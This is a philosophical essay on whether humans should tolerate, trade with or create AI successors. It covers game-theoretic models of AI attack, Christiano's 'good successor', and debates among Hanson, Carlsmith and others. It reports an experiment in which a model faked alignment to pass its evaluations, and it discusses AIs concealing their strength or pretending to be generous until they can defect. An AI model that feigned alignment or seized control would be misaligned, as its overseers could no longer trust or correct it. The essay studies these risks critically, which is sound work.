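Sometimes no version of the right would work even if everyone respected it. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans who exploit an AI must leave it at least 1,000, or it will do better by fighting. The humans then get at most 2,999, so they would rather ignore the AI and get 3,000. But if they ignore it, the AI can get 3,999 by attacking.

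Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They have ordinary deals in mind, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in return for computing power that it could use as it liked. Each deal would benefit both sides and be small enough for a court to enforce. Salib and Goldstein don't expect humans and AIs to sign a contract not to destroy each other, since there might be no court left to enforce it.

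In Salib and Goldstein's model, a deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all trade. Trade is therefore worth more than an attack after 1,667 deals, which total 5,001. This calculation leaves out discounting, and a footnote says that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only for a very patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, even an endless series of deals is worth only 30. Trade can be worth more than an attack only if the discount factor is above 0.9994.

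How patient the AI must be depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade every day, it could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace, but if they trade once a year, it would have to value next year almost exactly as much as this one. The fixed prize of 5,000 is a bigger weakness, since an AI that seized everything could keep using it, as in the example of the land.

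There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern humans, and in neither case could one side have cheaply replaced everything the other supplied.

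Trade also does not stop either side from attacking out of fear that the other will attack first, even when both would profit most from peace. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting these rights early, while humans could still force AIs to work without pay, because giving up that advantage would make humans' goodwill easier to believe.

### When elimination is cheap

How much humans could keep under a peace would depend on how well they could fight. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 percent from fighting, so each would prefer any peace that gave it more than that.

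If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, it could expect to get about 94 percent of them by fighting. It would therefore accept peace only if humans kept less than 6 percent. As its victory became more certain and the war less destructive, the share it would let humans keep would fall to nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept that if the first AIs considered for rights were already this strong, humans would die whether or not they granted those rights.

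An AI that could easily defeat humans might still spare them if they were useful to it, and people can be useful even to someone who is better than they are at everything. Salib and Goldstein describe a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing the work herself. Similarly, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power to find them.

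This arrangement fails if humans use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI that was short of chips could pay its workers in food and electricity, but one that was short of energy would do better to keep the energy and let the workers starve. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. That could save the people working for the prime-number AI. A paperclip maximizer, however, would always be short of matter, including the matter in people, houses and farms. Trade is therefore weakest as a protection against the expansionist agents that most threaten humans.

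Trade could also make an AI so rich that it no longer needs to trade. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight. They also oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce or a general right to privacy, because an AI could use privacy to hide how strong it had become.

Finally, they suggest that humans keep some ability to hurt an attacker. An off switch that worked only some of the time would make an attack riskier. Humans might also build a system that would cripple advanced chip production if they were defeated. Hume's creatures had no claim to justice because they could not make their resentment felt. Such a device would let humans do so, but it would also alarm an AI that had never meant to attack.

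### Trading places

Once the stronger side can win easily and needs nothing from the weaker side, the weaker side has to rely on the stronger side's character. In 2018 Paul Christiano asked which AIs humans could be glad to leave in charge even if the AIs were not trying to do what humans want. He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an AI that does try to do what humans want.

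Christiano warns against confusing whether such an AI's welfare matters with whether people should welcome what it would do with the universe. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still fill the galaxies with something worthless. He finds it just as realistic to picture an automated corporation spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit as to picture AIs as humanity's children. People who think of them as children tend to expect the best of them.

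*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which quotes Christiano, is more optimistic. It attributes much of the pessimism about these AIs to the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer and cites an informal Twitter poll as evidence. The poll may help explain why people are pessimistic, but it cannot show whether they are wrong.

Christiano's own reason for hope is the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who can give him little in return, largely because he would want their help if their places were exchanged. He is inclined to extend this idea of reciprocity as fairness to aliens. He thinks humans might be in much the same position toward an AI that nobody could align as toward an alien civilization, since humans would hold all the power only because they came first. If the alternative were a serious risk of extinction, a good citizen of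 the cosmos might prefer to let the AI take over. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilizations as humans did, but he expects differences.

To explore a case without such differences, he describes a way of choosing a successor by simulation:

1. A civilization simulates a planet like its own until intelligent life evolves there.
2. It stops the simulation when the simulated people are slightly less advanced than it is.
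3. It tests whether they would hand control to a simulated civilization of their own rather than risk extinction.
4. If they would, it shows them the real world and lets them take over.

If every generous civilization did this, they would in effect exchange worlds, and all of them would avoid the gamble. Without the third step, ungenerous civilizations would keep their own worlds and also receive those of others. If only one civilization in ten passed the test, the builders would need ten attempts on average. Christiano considers the plan implausible and calls it insane. He uses it to argue that at least some AIs that do not share human goals would be good successors.

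Christiano also gives a self-interested reason for generosity. Humans might themselves be in a simulation run by someone testing whether they are generous. If so, generosity could get them out, which makes fairness a matter of strategy again. One reader worried that people who already cared about strangers might count the same reason twice and become too generous. Christiano replied that the golden rule came to him before any distinction between what he values and how he should act, and that he might accept some double counting.

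### Testing for generosity

A generous civilization would be a poor choice of successor if it then gave its new world to anyone who asked. The testers therefore have to predict how it would choose its own successor, and it would have to make the same prediction about the civilization it chose. A critic pointed out that a perfectly simulated civilization must use less computing power than the one simulating it, so each transfer would go to a smaller civilization. Christiano answered that the testers could make up the results of the simulated people's experiment and watch how those people reacted. He thought one could predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people.

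Pretence is harder to rule out, because people who suspect they are being tested have the same reason to behave well as a weak agent planning conquest. Christiano concedes that his argument depends on how accurately the testers can judge intentions and on whether someone could seem nice and defect later.

Even a fairly good test could mislead the testers if generosity is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 civilizations are generous, and that the test passes 95 percent of them. If it also passes 20 percent of the other 900, then 95 generous civilizations and 180 pretenders will pass, so only about a third of those that pass will be generous. If only 1 percent of the others can fool the testers, that share rises to about 91 percent.

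There is some evidence that an AI can pretend in this way. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of its model Claude, which decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. The experiment shows why a good test result is not enough to establish that an AI is aligned. Because the researchers set out to make such a model, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce one.

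Testers could tempt an agent when it believes nobody is watching. Suppose it can steal something worth 40, but expects to gain 1,000 by betraying humans in twenty rounds' time, once they trust it. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, that betrayal is worth about 122 to it now, so it will leave the 40 alone. The more the agent expects to gain later, the less testers learn from offering it a small temptation.

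It would be better to examine how the agent makes decisions and whether its restraint depends on believing that someone may be watching. Gauthier's argument for honesty also relies on people being able, to some extent, to judge one another's real intentions. Humans can do this partly because they have known other humans all their lives. They have no such experience with a new kind of mind and would need scientific tools to make up for it.

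An agent that always suspected it was being tested might behave well forever, and its neighbours would then be as safe as if it were generous. But they would lose that safety if it stopped suspecting this, perhaps after it had explored millions of galaxies and found no sign of an observer.

Humans might not do well on such a test themselves. Salib and Goldstein call the human record of granting costly rights out of goodness "spotty, at best" and give factory farming as an example, which a successor could take as evidence of how humans treat the weak. People might reply that animals, unlike humans and the successor, cannot make agreements. The successor would have some reason to doubt this defense, because infants show that someone who cannot make agreements may still be owed protection.

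### Generosity and good values

Suppose the test worked perfectly and left two candidates. The first has poor values, since it mostly wants paperclips, but it is generous and would have left humans plenty of room if they had been at its mercy. The second has good values, including a love of music, friendship and joy, but it would leave nothing to anyone else.

The generous candidate is safer for the people alive today, but the grudging one might fill the universe with better things. Suppose the first would leave 1 percent of Ord's twenty billion galaxies to others, who would use them well, while the second would fill them all with happy lives. Someone who valued every happy galaxy equally would think the second future a hundred times as good. Even if there were only an even chance that the second candidate's values were good, its future would still be worth fifty times as much in expectation,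 assuming that bad values would leave the galaxies worthless and not full of suffering.

On this way of counting, the generous candidate wins only if it leaves others a much larger share. But a liberal who accepts the harm condition would not count this way. The grudging candidate would have no more right than a paperclip maximizer to kill or rob people to make room for its civilization, however happy that civilization might be.

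Christiano's exchange of worlds is another reason to prefer generosity. If generous civilizations hand their worlds to one another, humans might lose this universe to a successor with strange values while people with human values gain one elsewhere. This would require other civilizations to exist and their choices to be linked to humanity's, even though they and humanity could never communicate. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about this indirect benefit than about what a successor did here, but he found the theory very confusing.

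The two candidates may also be less common than the comparison suggests. One critic argued that people would trust Christiano's simulated civilization only because they expected it to share many of their values. If generosity usually comes with other good qualities, testing for it is a rough way to find them. And an agent that would give weaker strangers nothing lacks kindness, which is one of the values people would most like a successor to have.

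A test of how an agent treats its neighbours could miss how it treats the minds it creates. An AI indifferent to suffering might respect every border it had agreed to and still build billions of workers that feel pain, because pain was an efficient way to guide them. Testers would also need to check how it treats those workers.

Christiano would still much rather have an AI that does what humans want, because humans could then take their time before making any irreversible choice. He regards a good successor as a plausible second choice if building such an AI proves too difficult. When pressed, he guessed that a good successor could recover 25 percent of the value otherwise lost by building an unaligned AI, but said that with more thought he might revise the figure to zero or to more than 90 percent.

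## Successors that do not exist yet

Humans would have to build Christiano's good successor, whereas the sects, parties and aliens in most of the other cases already exist when someone has to decide how to treat them. Suppose a laboratory has a design for an AI that would compose wonderful music and end every other way of life, and the engineers never build it. If the AI existed and kept the peace, a liberal might have to leave it alone. This raises the question of whether refusing to build it is just an earlier and easier way of suppressing it.

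### Hanson's charge

Hanson, the economist who modelled the race to settle space, thinks much of the fear of AI is a form of intolerance. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he calls it *othering*, which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. Most people say they disapprove of othering, even of animals, but Hanson thinks othering AIs is becoming respectable.

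Hanson makes his main argument in a second Quillette article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He says evolution has made people wary of rivals who live alongside them and fond of their descendants, however different those descendants are. Human-level AIs do not exist yet, so he thinks they cannot be rivals. He counts them as descendants because people pass on their ways of behaving mostly through culture, and they are now passing on their art, laws, markets and friendships to AIs. In his view, people who want to fight these AIs for being strange are applying the wrong instinct.

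Hanson compares this to a proposal that nobody should ever leave Earth. Space is much bigger than Earth, so those who left and their descendants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone who stayed. He says it could make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but before anyone has left, both are future descendants, and he sees no general reason to favour one over the other.

He also expects humans to change enormously even without AI. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that future humans will have very different values and will push older generations out of power, perhaps by violent revolution. He thinks reason has only modestly influenced how values changed in the past. Someone who dreads all this from AIs but accepts it from her great-grandchildren is therefore showing favouritism. Hanson objects that the people most worried about AI want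 AIs "thoroughly brainwashed to love us", which they would not demand of most humans or companies.

Hanson (2025) presses the point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. As Hanson reads them, they argue that training a mind tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful, so powerful AIs will probably kill us and create little of value. Hanson answers that by the same reasoning we should stop our human descendants from existing, since culture and natural selection will change them in ways we can't predict, and they too will be more powerful than we are.

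The argument from descent is weaker than it looks. Natural selection may explain why people love their grandchildren, but it does not show that they should love anything that inherits their habits. In another Overcoming Bias post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson uses "descendant" so broadly that it covers novels, computer viruses and pebbles that other pebbles have knocked along. One commenter replies that broadening the word does not extend people's concern for their children to everything it now covers. A person can also decide not to create a descendant in this broad sense, such as a computer virus, without being a bigot.

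Hanson thinks some descendants deserve more indulgence than others, and he lists those who "least hurt other descendants" among the most deserving. An intolerant successor would do badly by this standard, so Hanson has his own reason to prefer a different successor.

The comparison with space also leaves out the people who would be living on Earth when the settlers came back. Suppose a couple knew that their next child would grow up to kill his older sister. They would have an excellent reason not to conceive him, even though the two children are not rivals yet.

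### People who would welcome replacement

Some people go further and look forward to AIs taking humanity's place. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life. Musk answered that he was pro-human. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This report has only other people's accounts of Page's view, so it is hard to say what he would think of a successor that took over by force.

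In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error), suggests seeing AI as a major new stage that the universe was bound to reach. He thinks people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure." But something can be inevitable and still be bad, as death is. Sutton also says that people should avoid centralized control based on fear, both in politics and with AI, and seek decentralized cooperation. An intolerant successor would end such cooperation, so Sutton's political views are a reason not to build one.

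Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, is more selective. He argues that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Presumably some do not, and Faggella would have to reject those.

The idea of worthy successors has met resistance even at a symposium devoted to it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at the invitation-only event that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people want AI to replace humanity, but those few have great influence.

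*Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacement even by an AI that would produce more total value. Its author would rather see humanity's actual descendants spread over the planets more slowly, though he accepts that trying to create a worthy AI successor would make sense if extinction were nearly certain. Preferring one's own descendants is not in itself intolerant, though Page might call it speciesist. A woman who leaves her house to her daughter does not wrong a more deserving stranger or show intolerance toward him. She would be intolerant if she drove him out of his own house.

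### When fear of difference is reasonable

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that people have often mistaken harmless strangers for dangerous ones, but says that liberal tolerance "has never been a blank check". In Carlsmith's example, if Bob differs from his neighbours in that he likes murdering people, they may reasonably fear him and try to stop him.

Carlsmith breaks the charge into three steps. The first is that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone and to leave the future worthless. The second is that both expectations are false. The third is that the extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism toward one's own group.

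Carlsmith thinks nearly everything depends on whether AIs will share human values and stay peaceful. Hanson expects them to share many human values because companies will build them to do human jobs, and he expects law and competition to keep them peaceful, as they do humans. Carlsmith answers that an AI could learn a human job without acquiring human values, and he doubts that the law would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the hard power.

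A commenter on the essay defends Hanson by pointing out that AIs may not unite. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they have little reason to, because their interests differ. This is a good answer to scenarios in which every AI automatically takes the same side, but it is less reassuring if the successor is a single mind or many copies of one.

Hanson and Carlsmith are arguing about what AIs in general will be like. Once someone stipulates that a particular successor is intolerant, Hanson can no longer object that people are imagining its hostility. He can still say that people are too quick to believe AIs are intolerant, and a laboratory would need good evidence that a design was intolerant before acting on that belief. But an engineer who had that evidence and refused to build the AI would not be showing prejudice.

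The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet approaching Earth and learn from its messages that the aliens plan to kill all humans and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own, but humans might be able to stop them with a microbe or a computer virus.

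Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans against the aliens. He thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. The aliens' intelligence does not cancel anyone's rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace humans by force.

To defend themselves against the fleet, humans would have to kill living, intelligent beings, whereas refusing to build an equally hostile AI would kill nobody. If self-defence justifies destroying the fleet, refusing to build the AI seems at least as easy to justify.

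### What to do about human descendants

Hanson's point about future humans is harder to answer, and Carlsmith partly grants it. He accepts that if humans would drift toward values that we would find worthless even after careful thought, people who care about the future have a reason to influence human values as well. This makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks plans to shape the values of AIs should make us uncomfortable too.

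Hanson's supporters can point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks failed to make their descendants more Greek. Carlsmith says this proves little, since almost anyone is glad to have come into existence with the values they have. Beings who loved causing suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing.

Carlsmith proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would, on reflection, be glad about how values changed. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have come to see that it was wrong if someone had explained why. If so, preventing later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change. If the Greeks would still be horrified after hearing all our arguments, it is strange to offer their example to people deciding how much to leave to chance.

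In another essay in the series, Carlsmith warns against refusing successors merely because their values differ from one's own. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values could leave the future almost worthless. His example is a world without boredom, whose inhabitants repeat one perfect experience forever. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with that world. If small differences are enough to disqualify an agent, Yudkowsky should distrust those friends too, and each person should distrust nearly everyone else. Someone about to fall in love or read a good book might even have to distrust her future self.

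Difference alone is a poor reason for rejecting a successor, and it can even reduce conflict. Hanson remarks in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, that people who want a house by the sea should be pleased when richer families prefer the mountains. A laboratory that refused to build any unfamiliar mind would deserve much of his criticism, but it could refuse only minds that would suppress others and still build AIs whose music or religion its engineers found baffling.

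### Tolerating a mind and creating one

To tolerate something is to refrain from suppressing it, and people can suppress only what exists. A government that closes a monastery suppresses the monks, who lose their home and their way of life, but people who never found a monastery suppress nobody, even if they dislike monks. Likewise, people who never build an AI do not suppress it, because there is no mind to suppress.

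Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a rolling boulder. If it keeps going, it will hit a button that creates Alice, who wants only paperclips. A bystander can divert it to another button that creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Diverting the boulder does not brainwash Alice, because she does not exist. If she already existed, breaking into her house at night to alter her brain would be very different.

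Preventing the creation of a new mind can wrong people who already exist, even though it is not intolerant toward the mind that is never created. A regime that forbade a religious minority to have children would plainly be intolerant toward the minority's living members. In the same way, a government that stopped an engineer from building a strange AI would be restricting her and would owe her a reason. It could argue that the AI would attack other people. If the AI was harmless and officials just found it distasteful, the government would need a much better argument.

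The distinction also depends on when the mind comes into existence, which may be unclear for an AI. Carlsmith explains that developers train an AI by repeatedly changing its internal connections until they like how it behaves. Partway through training, the system may already be someone like Alice, with moral standing and a wish to keep her values. If developers then trained those values away, they could no longer say that they had simply created Bob instead of Alice.

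Carlsmith thinks it is sometimes permissible to change someone's values against their will. He imagines a Nazi who is about to shoot five children, and a bystander whose only weapon is a dart containing a drug that would permanently make the Nazi kind. He thinks the bystander may use the dart, since she would be allowed to kill the Nazi, but that she may not use it on a neighbour who peacefully stacks paperclips in her own garden. An AI that is ready to kill people is more like the Nazi. An AI that has violent beliefs but would never act on them is a harder case, and developers would do better to settle such questions before they train an AI with a stake in the answer.

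### Lewis's conditioners

Even if makers wrong nobody by leaving a mind uncreated, they still decide what the minds they do create will care about. C. S. Lewis feared this kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where he imagined science eventually letting one generation decide what all later ones would value. A few hundred people, whom he called the *conditioners*, would rule over billions not yet born. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have determined how they used them.

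Lewis approved of teaching children values. He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the *Tao*, and thought a good teacher passes on this law, which binds her as much as her pupils. He compared such teachers to "old birds teaching young birds to fly". The conditioners no longer believe in this law, so they treat people as a poultry-keeper treats his birds, shaping them for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis concluded that without a belief in objective value, ruling others is always tyranny.

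Carlsmith replies that this would make most parents tyrants. A small child has no settled values for her mother to consult, so a mother who teaches her to share is partly deciding who she will be. If no objective law exists, Lewis has to count her teaching as poultry-keeping too. If such a law does exist, that would not by itself entitle people to force others to accept it, just as Christians can believe their faith is true and still oppose the Inquisition.

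Carlsmith also denies that somebody's choice to create Bob makes Bob less free. Suppose Bob receives a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, and his maker knew that he would choose joy. Nobody threatens Bob or locks him up. He can think for as long as he likes, and he chooses joy because he loves it. His values must have come from somewhere, and he would be no freer if they had come from chance.

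This is a good answer on Bob's behalf, but Lewis also worried about a few people having power over everyone who comes later. Carlsmith concedes that creating happy people can be tyrannical. His example is a dictator who fills the future with contented copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Even if each copy were as free as Bob, the dictator would still have made a decision that other living people had a right to share in.

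Makers cannot avoid the problem by leaving a mind's values to chance. Carlsmith points out that undirected nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, and that if one group stops influencing the future, others will continue to. He recommends great caution in choosing the values, since the new minds might resent them or their makers might regret the choice.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes giving AIs the habit of considering moral arguments and sometimes changing their priorities as a result. The makers would then have less control over what their successors eventually value. But moral arguments might persuade these AIs to abandon tolerance as well as bad views.

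One compromise would be to make a successor's respect for other people's boundaries hard to change and leave most of its other values open. Humans would still be making a choice for the successor, and it might one day resent that. But they would control much less than the conditioners wanted to, and the successor would not have to serve humans against its will, as the AIs that Hanson fears would. It could refuse to work for humans, find their art dull and move to another star without attacking anyone.

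### Whether the paradox forbids a welcome

It may seem obvious that someone who accepts Popper's paradox, on which unlimited tolerance destroys itself, must refuse to welcome an intolerant successor. Welcoming a successor means creating it or handing it control of the future. The argument would run as follows:

1. An intolerant successor would suppress other ways of life once it was able to.
2. People owe tolerance only to those who would return it.
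3. So nobody owes this successor tolerance.
4. Creating it or giving it control would do far more for it than tolerating it.
5. So nobody owes it a welcome either.
6. So it would be wrong to welcome it.

Rawls would dispute the second step, since he thinks people may have to tolerate a sect that has no right to complain. Even if the first five steps are sound, the sixth does not follow, because people may give away things they do not owe. A landlady who lives alone may give a violent man a free room even if she owes him nothing, because she is risking only her own safety.

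Her decision looks different if she has other lodgers. They have a claim to be safe in their rooms, and she may not give a key to someone she knows will attack them. The conclusion about the successor needs a similar premise, that it is wrong to give an agent power it will use to suppress people who have a claim not to be suppressed and have not agreed to it.

With this premise, the conclusion follows in any ordinary case, because most of the eight billion people alive have never heard of the laboratory, and its engineers cannot consent for them. But the premise is a version of the harm condition, and the paradox adds very little to the argument. The same premise would also rule out building a paperclip maximizer, which is not intolerant of anyone's beliefs.

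A follower of Popper might answer, correctly, that people who value tolerance have a reason not to let it disappear, and so a reason not to build the successor. But that reason will not persuade someone who thinks a greater mind would be worth the loss of tolerance. To show that he is doing wrong, and not just that he values tolerance less than they do, his critics have to point to the people his choice would harm.

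Those with a claim include everyone now alive, the children who will be born before the successor takes over whatever anyone decides, any aliens it would reach, and existing AIs with moral standing. If an AI that is never built has no complaint about never existing, neither do future humans who would live only if nobody built the successor. Someone who wants humanity to continue for a million years can appeal to what living people hope for, or to the value of human lives, but she cannot say that the successor would violate the rights of people who will never be born.

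The gap matters most when nobody with a claim is left to protect. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone next year, and the only thing humans can send to safety is a probe carrying an intolerant mind to a distant galaxy they know to be empty. Neither the paradox nor the added premise rules out launching it. The launch might be pointless or a fine last act, depending on what the mind would do there.

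### A successor with nobody left to exclude

Suppose the probe arrives and its descendants fill the galaxy, all agreeing with one another. They are intolerant only in the sense that they would crush any dissent that appeared. They also have nothing to tolerate, because nobody in their galaxy does anything they object to.

A second galaxy might have exactly the same kind of inhabitants, but with ancestors who took it by killing everyone who lived there. A million years later, a visitor could not tell the two galaxies apart. Popper's argument and the harm condition both give us reason to condemn the killing, but no more reason to condemn how the present inhabitants live than to condemn life in the first galaxy.

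Anyone who thinks that both galaxies are bad needs some view about what makes a world good, such as the view that filling galaxies with paperclips wastes them. Alexander has such views as well as a concern for rights. He hopes that a successor would be conscious, consist of distinct individuals, and care about art and philosophy. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they enjoy robots more than real relationships. Nobody is murdered, and the new civilization remembers its human ancestors fondly. A reader may still find the story sad, even though nobody in it is intolerant.

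However, the galaxy might not stay unanimous. Hanson expects values to keep drifting, and a few copying errors could eventually produce a mind that disagreed with its neighbours. If the neighbours deleted that mind or rewrote its values, they would again be suppressing someone, much as the Baby-Eaters did when they executed heretics.

The people who launched the probe should have thought about this dissenter. They would have created both the dissenter and its persecutors, and a parent who knows that one of her children will torment another is not excused by having given life to both. The launch would be easiest to defend if the copying were so reliable that no dissenter ever appeared, because the successor's intolerance would then never affect anyone.
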